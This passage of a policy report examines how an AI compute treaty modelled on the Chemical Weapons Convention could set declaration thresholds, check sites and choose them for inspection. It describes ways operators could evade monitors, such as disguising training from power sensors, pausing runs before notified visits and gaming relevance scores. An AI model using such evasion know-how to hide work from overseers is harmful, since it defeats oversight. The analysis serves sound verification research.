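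A rule that covered only chips with high-bandwidth memory would include some that are not AI chips and miss some that are. Fugaku's processors have this memory but are not AI chips, while the Cerebras chip doesn't need it because its memory is on the processor itself. A treaty could miss fewer AI chips by covering any chip that either has high-bandwidth memory or reads its memory at two terabytes per second or more. That would include the Cerebras chip and leave out gaming cards for now, but the fastest gaming cards already read at about 1.8 terabytes per second, so the threshold would soon need revising.

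A bigger problem is that nearly every accelerator sold for data centres has this memory, including the H20. The memory separates AI chips from other chips but does not show which AI sites deserve attention, and nitrogen would have had the same defect as a criterion in the CWC.

Fast links between chips are a better sign of purpose, because training depends on them more than running a finished model does. But rule-writers have not settled on a speed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). BIS proposed 300 a year later, and the draft treaty uses 25.

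Link speed is a poor trigger because the operator can change it. After filing its declaration, a company could buy faster switches and cables within weeks. Large models now run across many chips at once, so sites that do no training also buy fast links. Training is also becoming possible over slower links. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that several sites of around 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together. Nvidia has already got round one export rule by slowing the links on its A800 chip.

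So memory is the better trigger, because it is fixed and countable, and link speed belongs on the form that the operator fills in.

### What could be exempt

The CWC exempts sites that make only hydrocarbons, and the equipment at these sites is of little use for making weapons. Bitcoin mining machines are the closest equivalent, and they need no exemption because their total processing performance is zero. But a Bitcoin mine also has land and a large power connection, which can take an AI company years to obtain, and several American mining companies have already converted sites to AI. The treaty could ignore a mine until accelerators are installed there, and then count only the accelerators.

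It would be a mistake to exempt clusters by use, such as weather forecasting, film rendering or online advertising, though operators would also ask for this. Unlike an oil refinery, a cluster that forecasts the weather can switch to the restricted work with a change of software. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that their proposed inspectorate considers safe. These exceptions are from limits on training, and the inspectorate would still know where the cluster is. It would lose that knowledge if the cluster were exempt from declaration.

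A conditional exemption is more promising. Scher and Thiergart suggest physically limiting the data that can pass in and out of a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other and a very slow one to everything else, fast enough to send out text but too slow for the updates that training requires. A site that accepted such limits could have lighter duties. Someone would still have to visit to confirm the wiring, though, so the limits could justify fewer inspections but not leaving the site off the list.

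Armed forces and intelligence agencies would want to be left out altogether. Scher and colleagues would keep military and intelligence sites in the system but vary the checks with each site's sensitivity, relying more on instruments and less on foreign visitors.

### Three existing thresholds in one unit

The 2023 US executive order required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large cluster to report its location and total computing power. BIS's proposed rule set the reporting threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 300 gigabits per second, and would have required companies to report every quarter any covered activities they planned for the next six months. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters or AI models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final.

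The European Union's threshold is meant to save energy. According to the European Commission, a 2023 change to the EU's energy efficiency law requires data centres with a power demand above 500 kilowatts to report data, which the Commission uses to judge how efficiently they use power and water. The requirement applies regardless of what the computers do.

Scher and colleagues set their limit of 16 H100-equivalents to match their limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where the draft begins to require approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where training becomes illegal. They also wanted the limit to be high enough to spare hobbyists, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster also comes under the draft if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. This covers a cluster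 of 14 H20s, for example, which has only about as much computing power as two H100s.

| Rule | Threshold as written | In H100-equivalents | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, 2024 | 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 at 16 bits, or 50,500 at 8 bits | 0 to 15 companies |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kW | About 500, if the site holds only H100s | About 2,100 sites in the EU |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | No published count |

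The largest of these thresholds is more than 6,000 times the smallest. A site could be far below the 2024 US threshold and still have 1,000 times the compute that the draft treaty allows.

The number of sites worldwide above each level is uncertain, but the total number of chips limits it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. If each is equivalent to one H100, at most 2,020 sites can hold 10,000 or more. The real number must be lower, since some sites hold far more than 10,000.

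For a rough estimate, suppose that 80 per cent of the chips are in sites averaging 40,000 chips, 15 per cent in sites averaging 2,000, 4 per cent in sites averaging 300, and 1 per cent in clusters averaging 40. These shares are guesses.

| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Most sites possible | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,020 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 20,200 | 1,900 |
| 150 | 135,000 | 4,600 |
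| 16 | 1.3 million | 9,700 |

The last figure is the weakest. If 5 per cent of the chips were in the smallest clusters, there would be about 25,000 of those clusters alone. The other figures can be loosely checked against Pilz and Heim, who estimated that in 2023 the world had about 540 data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Most of those held no AI chips, and companies have built a great deal since.

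### An illustrative definition

Suppose a treaty's list names training clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents. A category for everything else could then read roughly as follows.

1. A *site* is a building or group of neighbouring buildings, whoever owns the machines inside, together with any other location whose machines work on the same job.
2. The government must declare a site if its processors of all kinds add up to 1,000 H100-equivalents or more.
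3. It must also declare a site with 150 H100-equivalents or more in chips that have high-bandwidth memory or read their memory at two terabytes per second or more.
4. Sites that the treaty already lists are left to the stricter rules for them, and processors that cannot run AI models count as zero.
5. Any site that must be declared is open to inspection.

The figure of 1,000 is close to the licensing threshold of 10¹⁸ operations per second in one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Another proposal starts at a tenth of that. The lower figure of 150 has the same ratio to 1,000 as the CWC's 30 tonnes has to 200. The fifth rule departs from the CWC, which exempts some declared plants from routine inspection.

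Five invented sites show how these rules would work.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power | Declared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hall with 40,000 H20s that runs a chatbot | 6,000 | 23 MW | Yes |
| A university supercomputer with 10,000 ordinary processors | 200 | 5 MW | No |
| A bitcoin mine | 0 | 75 MW | No |
| A data centre where five companies each keep 120 H100s | 600 | 0.6 MW | Yes |
| A cloud gaming company with 4,000 gaming cards | 1,300 | 2.4 MW | Yes |

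The chatbot hall, which American controls on listed chips would miss, is well above both thresholds.

The university machine draws ten times the power at which European data centres must report, but has little AI capacity. Its 200 H100-equivalents exceed the lower threshold, but its ordinary processors lack the kind of memory that makes that threshold apply, so only the threshold of 1,000 does.

Whether the shared data centre must report depends on how the treaty defines a site. Under the CWC's test of one operational control, none of the five tenants would reach 150. If the treaty counted the whole building, the landlord would have to report. Landlords would object that they rent out space and power and do not know what is in the racks, so the treaty would also have to require tenants to tell them.

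The cloud gaming company is like a methanol plant under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a large and harmless site that takes up space on the list. Raising the general threshold to 2,000 would remove the company, but it would also remove any evader who built a cluster from 5,000 gaming cards.

A site just under the limit could still do a lot of computation. A company that ran 140 H100s in one building at half speed for a year, using 8-bit numbers, would complete about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of 2024. This is the best argument for a limit nearer to theirs.

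### What the operator would report

A form for compute could ask for the kind of fact that the CWC's short form leaves out and still fit on a page:

- the owner, the operator and the address;
- the capacity, as one of four ranges (150 to 1,000, 1,000 to 3,000, 3,000 to 10,000, or more than 10,000 H100-equivalents);
- the main chip models and the speed of the fastest network between machines;
- the main use, such as training, running models, science or rendering;
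- any customer that used more than a quarter of the capacity during the year;
- the capacity expected a year later.

Much of this has a precedent. European data centres must report their name, owner, operator, location, number of racks and type, which shows whether the site serves one company or several, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024). The draft treaty goes much further. Its register would include the quantity and type of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect. The treaty would also require an update at least every 90 days and 14 days' notice before any chip moves.

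Serial numbers would let inspectors notice when a company shows them the same chips at two sites. Requiring operators to report them seems excessive for thousands of sites that may never be inspected, and operators could instead keep the list on site for inspectors.

The line about customers is the least familiar and probably the most useful, since the company that owns a cluster is often not the one that trains a model on it. A quarter is an arbitrary share, and a customer who rented 20 per cent of ten sites would not appear on any form. Operators could close this gap by sending full customer lists to their own government, which would add up each customer's total and pass on only the large totals.

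### Burden, secrecy and completeness

BIS expected its 2024 rule to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or at least 333 hours each. At that rate, 4,600 sites would need 1.5 million hours. But the BIS estimate includes time to answer questions about the security and testing of AI models. If the one-page form took two working days per site, the total would be about 74,000 hours. Each site would have chips that cost millions of dollars, so the reporting burden alone is a weak objection.

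Europe has had less success in getting data centres to report their energy use. About 770 reported in the first round, roughly 36 per cent of those that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. First-year confusion probably explains some of the shortfall. But concerns about confidentiality compromised the second round too, and the data still had gaps and quality problems in September 2026, according to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). These are rich countries with working regulators, and compute is more sensitive than energy use, so a treaty body should expect gaps in its declarations.

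DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association, wanted companies to report once instead of to several authorities, and the authorities to erase the data within two years. Two years of records might be enough for an inspection, since inspectors at unlisted chemical plants in Britain look back no further than that, but would be too few to track how a site grows. The EU appears to be moving towards the industry's position on secrecy. The law firm Philip Lee reports that draft rules on energy labels would keep the figures for individual data centres confidential, except those shown on the label.

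The United States once rejected a way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might have exposed proprietary information, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) recount in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. A more serious worry for governments is that a rival could use a list of a country's AI sites and their capacities to choose targets. They have little reason to mind a rival learning the address of a urea plant from the CWC's lists. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage of gathering chips in known places that other states could disable them more easily, but a defence ministry would object to exactly that. A compromise would be to give exact addresses only to the inspectorate and show other members each country's totals, but rival governments could then no longer check the list against their own intelligence.

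Those who put completeness first reply that a partial list is worth little. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Outsiders can find only large omissions. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can identify most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents by their cooling equipment, while a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. A threshold of 150 would therefore depend mostly on company records and honest operators.

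Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings, because few factories make the chips. Chemical inspectors cannot track methanol this way, because it cannot carry a serial number. A chip register would show how many accelerators a country had bought, and the chips declared at its sites should add up to that number. The register would hold little information about chips sold before it began, and Koopmanschap and Barten think the owners of roughly a million chips are unknown.

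A threshold of 16 makes sense in a treaty that bans most training and puts inspectors in every large facility. If a treaty only required declarations, a threshold that low would multiply the number of declarations without giving anyone a way to detect missing ones. A starting threshold between 150 and 1,000 seems more sensible in that case.

Any threshold would become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, so a threshold of 1,000 would have to fall to about 12 after four years to cover the same ability. Their draft lets the head of the inspectorate change the cluster limit at once for 30 days, after which the change needs the consent of both the United States and China. This is much faster than the CWC's procedure for amending its schedules. But a limit of 12 would cover small offices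 and universities, and Scher and colleagues accept that, if the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually matter too. Their draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms, whereas no chemical treaty has had to restrict chemistry research in general.

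## What an inspector could establish at an unlisted compute site

An inspector at an unlisted chemical plant checks that the declaration is true and that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. At an unlisted compute site, an inspector would check that the operator declared its capacity correctly and that no prohibited training run is under way or has taken place. The treaty might, for example, prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

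Inspectors could check a site's computing capacity much more easily than its use. They can count accelerators, but the same chips do very similar arithmetic whether they are training a model or running a finished one for customers.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each verification method would take to develop. Researchers have since tested some of these methods.

| Method | What it can show | Development time, estimated in 2024 | State in late 2026 |
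|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips | Capacity | Under 1 year | Needs no new technology |
| Comparing power readings with a recorded baseline | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Under 2 years | Tests on single chips |
| Slowing the links between groups of chips | That a group is not part of a larger run | Under 1 year | Possible with existing network equipment |
| Job logs | What the operator says it ran | Under 1 year | Logs exist; protection against tampering is at the design stage |
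| Attestation by secure processors | What a chip is running | 2 to 5 years | Partial, on some chips |
| Re-running samples of declared work | That a declared job ran as described | 1 to 5 years | Research systems |

### Counting chips

Inspectors would count the servers, read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compare them with the operator's list. The sample can be small. If a tenth of the listed chips were missing or of a different model, inspectors checking 30 at random would find at least one of them 96 per cent of the time.

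An operator hiding capacity has more chips than it declared, and a sample drawn from its own list will never include the extra ones. To find them, inspectors would have to see every room with enough power and cooling for servers, and compare the site's electricity use with what the chips they had counted would use. The CWC's rules for unlisted plants would make that difficult, since inspectors must negotiate access to anything beyond the declared plants.

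With five days' notice, an operator could also take some servers away by lorry before inspectors arrived. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose cameras and monitored gates, so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed between visits.

### Power and network readings

Training has a recognisable pattern of power use because the chips update the model's parameters after each batch of data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not encountered before.

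They then disguised training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. An extra rule aimed at the parameter update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which a government with plenty of chips could tolerate.

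The chips' own sensors are cheaper to use than a probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a method that takes nine built-in readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Tested on nine models of GPU, it identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy without access to any code or data, though it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when training was disguised in the most difficult of the ways the method had not encountered before. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so the method needs chips that protect against forged readings.

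Scher and Thiergart proposed a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. Inspectors first record a chip's power use while it does declared work, and later look for departures from the recording. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

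The weak point is the initial recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the monitor can miss later training. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and then test the monitor with work they know to be training.

Kimpson's test used one chip and one small model, while a real site may have thousands of chips running hundreds of models. If each chip at a 1,000-chip site had the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would get more than 100 false alarms an hour. The test's one false alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but false alarms would clearly have to be far rarer than that.

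In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) estimated how much hidden work a power meter could miss. An operator can vary the energy that each operation uses, so the same amount of electricity can power a little computation or a lot. From measurements on Nvidia A100s, they calculated that in the worst case the hidden work could equal 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. A schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work could hide at least 41 per cent of capacity. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and observe the conditions under which the chips ran, the worst case fell to as little as 5.9 per cent.

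At a large site, even these percentages could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s can do at most about 3.1 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations in a year. If the A100 results carry over, 41 per cent of that is about 13 times the limit, and 5.9 per cent is almost twice the limit. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, looks for training in the power use of a whole site, which would avoid the need for a probe on every chip. It uses simulated power readings.

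The links between chips may be a better target than power. Inspectors could check a speed limit on the links between small groups of chips by examining the wiring and leaving a camera on it, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart suggested such limits and think they may be among the most effective methods available soon. The limits would also restrict honest operators, because a link slow enough to prevent training might carry text but not images or video.

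### Logs, attestation and re-running

Scher and Thiergart propose that, under a treaty, operators keep a full record of each training run, including its data, settings and copies of the model saved during training, so that someone else could repeat the run. Operators could start now, but they would write the records themselves and could edit or delete them.

Inspectors could use hashes to detect whether an operator had altered its records. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world that gives inspectors hashes of the traffic as it passes. The operator keeps the traffic. Later the inspectors pick some of the hashes, the operator has to produce the matching data, and a separate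 secure facility checks it. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

The device is still a design, though they expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through the cables, but does not directly prevent the work. It also depends on someone watching the building for other ways the results could get out.

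In attestation, a secure part of the chip signs a statement about the code the chip is running, using a secret key stored inside it. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could withstand an attack by a capable state. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, GPU attestation did not yet cover jobs spread across several GPUs. That claim rests on an earlier source, so newer products may do more.

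Scher and Thiergart also describe a separate secure processor, sealed in a tamper-proof box with the AI chip. Rival governments would both have to trust its maker. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device to avoid the need for such trust, because no single test gives enough assurance that a capable state has not hidden a flaw in a chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) also does without trusted hardware and measures a GPU's timing and memory delays. These can show that the chip is busy, but are much weaker evidence of what it is doing.

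Re-running a declared job gives the most direct evidence that it took place. Inspectors choose part of a logged run, repeat it in a data centre both sides trust, and compare the results. The results often differ slightly even when the declaration is honest, because different chips and software round numbers differently. *OVIG* (2026) describes a check that compares the corrections computed in each training step and allows for these differences. The method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces the computation needed by re-running only selected parts of a job, inside secure hardware. Both methods check whether a commercial provider did the work it declared, and a state would be a harder opponent.

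To rule out a prohibited run, inspectors would have to add up all the verified work and see whether enough chip time remained for one, because re-running a declared job does not show that the chips did nothing else. At 40 per cent of top speed, 1,000 H100s would take 29 days, or 8 per cent of a year, to perform 10²⁴ operations. The operator would therefore have to account for more than 92 per cent of the year's chip time, including idle time. Even honest records may not match the work the chips did. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations might have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

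### Conversion time and traces

Converting a chemical plant to make nerve agent takes time, and samples may reveal traces even after the equipment is washed. A cluster operator can switch from running a chatbot to training a model in minutes by starting a different program.

Little trace of a job remains in the chips after it ends. The next job overwrites their working memory, which also loses its contents when the power goes off. If the job trained a model, the product is a file that anyone with access can copy. A trillion-parameter model stored as 16-bit numbers takes up two terabytes and could be sent off site over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in under three minutes. The user may be a foreign company that rented the machines and then deleted its files, and the operator may not know what that company ran.

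Some evidence remains outside the operator's control. The electricity company has meter readings, the customer has invoices, and employees know what they worked on. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well. A month of heavy power use with little outgoing traffic would look more like training than running a chatbot, although a long scientific simulation might look much the same.

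### Testing a 24-hour visit

Under the CWC's limits for unlisted plants, inspectors would give 120 hours' notice and have 24 hours on site. At the site with 1,000 H100s, a small team could count the servers, about 125 of them, in a few hours. The team could also examine the network and look for undeclared rooms. It would leave with a fairly reliable figure for the capacity present that day.

Inspectors would learn much less about how the chips were being used. If a prohibited 29-day run were under way when the notice arrived, the operator could continue it for almost five more days, save its progress, and switch the chips to serving customers just before the team came. The run would resume after the inspectors left and take about 30 days in total. A power probe would record only what the operator chose to run during the visit.

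The team could not rely on a baseline recorded during the visit either. In an exploratory check, Kimpson found that a monitor using a baseline from one day flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days. Each recording covered only about four minutes, so a full day's recording might work better, but Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions.

A surprise visit might find a run in progress, especially if inspectors could read the code, and reading it needs no new technology. The CWC's five-day notice period is better suited to plants whose equipment takes longer than that to replace.

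A visit on five days' notice would still be useful if the operator had handed over hashes of its logs throughout the year. Inspectors could pick records from any date and demand the matching files, and the operator could not rewrite them in time. Any re-running could take place elsewhere after the visit.

### Trade secrets and customer data

Counting chips reveals little beyond the site's size and layout, but checking how they are used can expose code, model parameters and customers' data. Scher and Thiergart think this information could, in some futures, be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

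Some of the CWC's managed access measures would work in a data centre. For example, an operator could let inspectors choose servers at random. But the operator can't hide the contents of the computers and still let inspectors check what ran on them. A closer model for that check is the rule that chemical inspectors may analyse samples only for scheduled chemicals. A trusted facility could receive the full record of a job and tell inspectors only whether it matched the declaration. Both governments would have to believe that the facility leaked nothing, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also suggest using neutral inspectors who live at the site and have limited contact with their home countries.

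Under Cankaya and colleagues' design, the operator must keep the traffic it has hashed, including customers' questions and the answers, for as long as the treaty requires. Hospitals and banks might refuse to use such a service, and a cloud company that had promised to delete customers' data would have to change its terms.

Power readings contain no text, but they can still reveal sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of AI models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that even a series of bare compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side verify what inspectors collected. He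 writes that whether this can work against a state "remains conjecture".

### Monitoring between visits

Inspectors could offset some weaknesses of short visits by leaving instruments behind. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, keeps cameras and seals at declared nuclear sites. Remote monitoring suits compute sites because a large training run lasts for weeks in a fixed building. Continuous readings could detect the run before it finished, while a visit after someone had copied the model would come too late to prevent anything.

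States have sometimes relied on people for continuous monitoring. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. The arrangement lasted thirteen years. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that standing access, combined with cameras, power and network readings, controls built into the chips, and re-running computations, would be technically sufficient to prevent violations at monitored sites, but they did not assess the legal, commercial or political obstacles.

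Staffing would be one obstacle to continuous monitoring of unlisted sites. Under the illustrative definition, a rough estimate put 4,600 sites above the lower threshold. Thirty inspectors at each would mean 138,000 people, and the OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Monitoring would therefore have to rely mostly on instruments, and so far researchers have tested the most promising ones only on single chips.

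### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that even good instruments could not settle what a cluster is being used for. Kimpson's monitor raised alarms for real training, but also for a run that discarded every update, and so trained nothing, and for undeclared work unrelated to AI. An alarm shows that the chips did something the operator had not declared, and somebody must then investigate, usually with the operator's help.

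The distinction between training and running a model is also becoming less useful. Daley points out that letting a finished model reason for longer can add abilities without more training. Even a perfect test for detecting training would miss those abilities. It would also be of limited use at one site if a government had split a training run among several.

Verification also depends on how much doubt governments will accept. In early 1963, instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a test ban, the United States asked for seven, and the treaty signed later that year left underground tests out. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable disguise as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

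Supporters can reply that several imperfect checks are harder to defeat than one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, some on the chips, some around them and some that rely on people. The sceptics are right to doubt short visits, and power readings used alone. Their case is weaker against a combination of logs that the operator can't rewrite, re-running workloads and a full account of chip time, but nobody has tried that combination against a determined state.

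Where inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the operator to switch off the chips and inspectors to verify that they stay off. Inspectors could check this fairly easily even with today's instruments. But few governments would agree to shut down a site that translates documents or ranks advertisements just because inspectors had no adequate way to test what it was doing.

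## How to choose compute sites for inspection

An inspectorate could not visit every unlisted compute site, so it would have to choose among them, as the OPCW does with chemical plants. The OPCW designed its method for thousands of plants in dozens of countries, and AI compute is distributed very differently.

### Where the compute is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the rest. Inspectable OCPFs are more widely spread, with 59 per cent in Asia and 31 per cent in the regional group that includes Western Europe and the United States.

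Other methods give a similar American share. Epoch AI put it at about three-quarters in May 2025, using a database of known clusters. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) inventories 9,946 data centres and finds that the United States had 67 per cent of AI-oriented power capacity in 2024. If published building plans are carried out, the American share would rise to 73 per cent by 2030, and ten countries would together have 93 per cent.

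China's share is much less certain. It was 15 per cent in the May 2025 figures but only 5 per cent in Xie and colleagues' projection for 2030. The dates and measures differ, but missing data probably explains part of the gap. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's compute.

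Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that just 86 sites held 44 per cent of global AI compute in September 2026. Epoch AI has since extended its database to 99 sites, and the five largest have 28 per cent of the sites' combined power. The biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 1,500 times the general threshold in the illustrative definition. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

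Nobody has a good count of the smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Pilz and Heim estimated there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, and that even this range was probably too low because it missed many Chinese and company-owned sites.

### Three ways to divide 100 inspections

Suppose governments declare 1,000 unlisted compute sites, and the inspectorate can afford 100 visits a year. State A has 450 sites, State B has 250, and 60 other states have five each. The table shows how many visits each group would get under three rules, and each site's yearly chance of a visit.

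| Rule | State A | State B | The other 60 states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to sites | 45 visits, 10% per site | 25 visits, 10% per site | 30 visits, 10% per site |
| In proportion, with the CWC's cap | 20 visits, 4.4% per site | 15 visits, 6.0% per site | 65 visits, 21.7% per site |
| The OPCW's square-root rule for geography, alone | 8 visits, 1.7% per site | 6 visits, 2.4% per site | 86 visits, 28.7% per site |

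The CWC caps visits to each state at three plus 5 per cent of its sites, up to a maximum of 20. The formula gives 25.5 for State A, which therefore gets 20 visits, and 15 for State B. The 35 visits that the cap removes from these two states go to the others.

Under the square-root rule, State A gets 1 + ½√450, or 11.6 points, and State B gets 8.9. Each of the 60 small states has five sites and gets 2.1 points, so together they have 127 of the 148 points. Inspectors would visit a site in a small state about every three and a half years and a site in State A about every 57 years.

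The OPCW gives equal weight to geography and a relevance score, but the score shifts fewer visits to the large states than one might expect. Even if every site in States A and B scored 100 and every site elsewhere scored 10, the small states would still get about 73 of the 100 visits.

If States A and B had the same share of world compute as the United States and China, the square-root rule alone would send 14 per cent of visits to 82 per cent of the compute. The rule is defensible for chemical weapons because a small country with one multipurpose plant could make a militarily useful amount of nerve agent. A state with five small clusters is less worrying, because 150 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed would need more than six months to complete 10²⁴ operations, the limit on training in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

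### Hosts, owners and customers

Each OPCW inspection of an unlisted plant counts towards the allowance of the state where the plant stands, and that state is responsible for what happens there. Compute is easier to use from abroad than a chemical plant. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many clusters are available remotely. Data centres can also have foreign owners. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) found that American operators accounted for 18 per cent of 775 data centre projects outside the United States and 48 per cent of the investment. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025.

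The host government should still be responsible for the visit, because only it can order a company to admit inspectors. But the inspectorate could also track its visits by owner and visit several of each large owner's sites every year. A company that runs forty data centres probably uses the same logging software in all of them, so inspectors who find a fault at one site would learn something about the other thirty-nine.

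With a tally by owner, the United States could complain that inspectors were following its companies around the world, because most of the large owners are American. A tally by customer would partly meet that objection, but it depends on operators reporting who their customers are.

### A relevance score for compute

The chemical score, A15, multiplies five factors that the OPCW takes mainly from the short declaration. A compute score could work the same way. The factors and values below are illustrative and use the one-page form sketched earlier.

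| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Declared capacity in H100-equivalents | 1 for 150 to 1,000; 2 for 1,000 to 3,000; 4 for 3,000 to 10,000; 8 above that |
| L | Fastest network between machines | 2 at 100 gigabits per second or more, otherwise 1 |
| U | Largest user, including the owner | 3 if one user took more than a quarter of the capacity, otherwise 1 |
| E | Outside evidence | 5 if it points to at least a quarter more capacity than the operator declared, otherwise 1 |
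| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in three years or capacity has doubled since; otherwise the number of years divided by 3 |

The hypothetical chatbot hall with 6,000 H100-equivalents would score 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 if it has a fast network and its owner is the main user. The data centre that five companies share equally would score 2. The cloud gaming company would score 6, which is rather high for a harmless site.

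The score doesn't include the site's declared use, although A15 gives the product code a lot of weight. A chemical plant's product gives some indication of its reactors and staff, but an AI operator can switch from running a model to training one in minutes, and anyone planning a forbidden run would declare a harmless use.

Factor A covers the past three years, while the OPCW looks back ten, because compute sites change faster. Epoch AI found that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would grow about 35-fold in three years. The bands in factor S would also go out of date quickly, so it might be better to define them by rank, for example by giving the top value to the largest 5 per cent of declared sites.

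### How operators could lower their scores

Suppose the owner of the chatbot hall wants to avoid inspectors. It could route its work through five subsidiaries that each use a fifth of the capacity, which would cut U from 3 to 1 and the score from 24 to 8. It could also run a slower network on the day it fills in the form and install faster switches afterwards, which would cut the score to 4. Both steps might be lawful. Reporting 2,900 H100-equivalents instead of 6,000 would lower the score further to 2, the same as the shared data centre's.

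The lawful tricks have simple remedies. The form could include each customer's ultimate parent, as the American monthly reports already do for buyers, and the fastest network at any time in the year. The false capacity figure is harder to deal with. Outside evidence of the real size would multiply the score of 2 by 5, but the resulting 10 is still well below the honest score of 24. The inspectorate should therefore also replace the declared capacity with the outside estimate, which would raise the score to 20. An owner who used the two lawful tricks but reported the true size would score 4, so lying about size would lead to a higher score once the inspectorate had evidence of the lie.

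Such evidence exists for many large sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute estimates a site's power and compute from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Xie and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-oriented data centres by features such as rack density and liquid cooling, using facilities where public documents confirmed AI hardware or AI work. Of 451 candidates, 181 met their standard for direct evidence. They counted the rest as unresolved because a lack of public evidence does not prove a lack of AI.

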